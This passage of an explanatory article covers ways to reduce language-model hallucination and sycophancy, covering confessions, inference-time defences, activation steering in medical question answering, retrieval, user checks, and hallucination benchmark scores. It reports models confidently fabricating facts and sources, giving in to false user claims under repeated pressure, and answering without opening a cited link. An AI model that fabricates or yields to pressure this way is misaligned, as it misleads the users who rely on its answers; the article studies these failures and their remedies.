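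A confession doesn't prevent a fabrication, and it reaches the user only if the developer shows it. Confessions mostly missed violations when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. They are therefore most promising when a model has an internal sign of its ignorance but writes "fourteen wells" anyway. They will help less if the model treats the paper as familiar. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computation.

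### Five defences without retraining

Developers who can't retrain a model can change how they use it. The researchers behind *The Alignment Paradox* tested five such defences on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which made 324 near-certain errors on 4,422 questions:

| Defence | Near-certain errors removed | Correct answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prompt to express uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to re-examine its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
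| Sampling ten answers and taking the most common | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the model's late layers with earlier ones | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Withholding answers whose token probabilities show high uncertainty | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The researchers required a defence to keep at least 97% of correct answers, and the first two did not. Asking for a second look was especially damaging to a related model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which kept only 1.9% of its correct answers.

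The gains are also small in absolute terms, since 8.3% of 324 is 27 errors. The table counts only near-certain errors, whose token probabilities look safe by definition, so a filter based on those probabilities was bound to miss most of them. Hesitant errors are more common, and such a filter is better placed to catch them, so these figures don't show that the defences are useless against fabrication in general.

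The effect of a prompt also varies by model, since permission to reply "I do not know" helped Qwen3-8B far more than Mistral-7B.

### Steering against pressure

In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) changed a model's internal state while it wrote, to stop it from yielding to users. They began with pairs of replies about a patient's record, one faithful to the record and one that gave in to a false claim. They found the parts of the model whose activity differed most reliably between the two, and calculated a direction from the yielding replies to the faithful ones. Two detectors check each new user message, one for false claims and one for pressure, and the system pushes the model in the faithful direction only when a detector is triggered.

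The experiment tested two open models on 200 reconstructed hospital records. A user asked for a fact in the record, such as which department had treated the patient, and then insisted on a wrong answer four times with increasing force. Each model went through 600 of these conversations with and without steering.

| | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steered model held out longer | 551 | 487 |
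| Steered model gave in sooner | 12 | 48 |
| Time to generate replies, relative to unsteered | 1.85× | 1.03× |
| Valid corrections resisted (of 100) | 2 | 0 |

Without steering, MedGemma gave in during 570 of the 600 conversations, so the improvement is large. On ordinary questions, the detectors rarely responded and the answers hardly changed. The low number of resisted corrections matters because a model that never changed its answer would also do well in the first row. In those 100 cases, however, the user asked the model to check the record again without supplying the right answer.

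Steering needs access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can't apply it. The prompts in the experiment always contained the right answer, so the results show that steering can keep a model faithful to a document it has, but not whether it would stop a model from inventing the contents of one it lacks. The experiment also didn't measure escalation.

### What retrieval leaves behind

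Retrieval addresses missing knowledge directly by searching for relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised the untrained Llama's share of right answers from 32.1% to 37.7%. But the share of wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model abstained less. Documents on the right topic may have made the model more willing to answer even when they didn't contain the answer. Retrieval helped the untrained Qwen2.5-7B more, reducing its share of wrong answers from 61.4% to 46.5%.

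Retrieval and abstention training worked better together. With both, Llama got 44.4% of the questions right and 18.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, it still got more questions wrong (15.9%) than right (15.0%).

The remaining errors can be harder to notice because they come with a real source. In Fan and colleagues' test, for example, some claims went beyond what the cited page contained. Retrieval also adds a search step and more text for the model to process.

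### What a user can do

Asking the same question in a fresh conversation can expose a guess because the answer may change, as the titles given for Kalai's dissertation did. But getting the same answer again is little evidence that it is correct, because errors made with near certainty often recur. In Tran's test, starting a new chat did not correct any of the wrong answers.

Another check is to ask the model about a single claim in a fresh conversation. GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims this way in the experiment on snowballing errors, but it could work out or recall the answers to many of those questions, whereas it couldn't work out how many wells a paper describes.

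Neutral wording mainly protects answers that are already right. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rarely abandoned correct answers when the user only asked it to double-check. A user who suspects an error is therefore better off not suggesting a replacement if they want to learn what the model would answer without help. They could also ask whether the model knows a paper before asking what the paper argues. That would avoid presupposing that it does, but none of the studies described here compared the two wordings, and Gemma tended to claim to know even unfamiliar names.

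Opening the cited source is the most reliable check, and it is how researchers identify fabrications. But it takes time. Xu and colleagues spent a month checking references by hand. No one has measured how many fabrications ordinary users would catch this way.

Pasting in the relevant text is safer than giving a link, because the model may fail to open the link and answer anyway. The model can still misread pasted text, so it is worth asking for the passage behind each claim and finding it in the original.

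### What the developers' standards ask for

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, emphasizes avoiding confident errors. According to OpenAI, indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong.

Like a three-way reward, OpenAI's principle ranks a wrong answer below an admission of uncertainty. Anthropic's standard is closer to RLCR, which also reduces the reward when a model gives a right answer with too little confidence. Both companies would presumably object to the fourteen wells, but they might disagree about a model that hedges on a fact it knows well, which Anthropic explicitly counts as a failure.

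These statements describe what the developers want, and a model can fall short of them, as Claude Mythos Preview sometimes did on questions with false premises.

### How current models score

Developers publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI quotes one comparison from the GPT-5 system card, on a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
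| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. These models are from 2025, and they differ in more than how often they abstain.

An independent benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), covers newer models and penalises wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its index can be written as

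index = % right − % wrong

and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. That rate is close to the chance that a model will make something up when it doesn't know.

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy in April 2026 but had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. On the index, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.5 at 20 and Opus 4.7 at 26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33.

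By September, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy at 67%. These figures make it possible to estimate how each model's answers divide up:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder, mostly abstentions | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% |
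| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

(The accuracy of Opus 4.7 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 are calculated from the index, as are the two middle columns. Rounding explains why one row adds up to 101%.)

By this estimate, Fable 5.1 answers far more questions correctly than Opus 4.7 but also gives slightly more wrong answers, because it abstains much less. This gives it a higher score on the index, where a guess raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about −5 and Opus 4.7 about −13, so both would do better by abstaining more often.

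MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate in September, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining almost every question it can't answer, and the rate doesn't measure how many questions it could have answered. Artificial Analysis has since released version 1.1 of the benchmark, so later scores may not be comparable with these.
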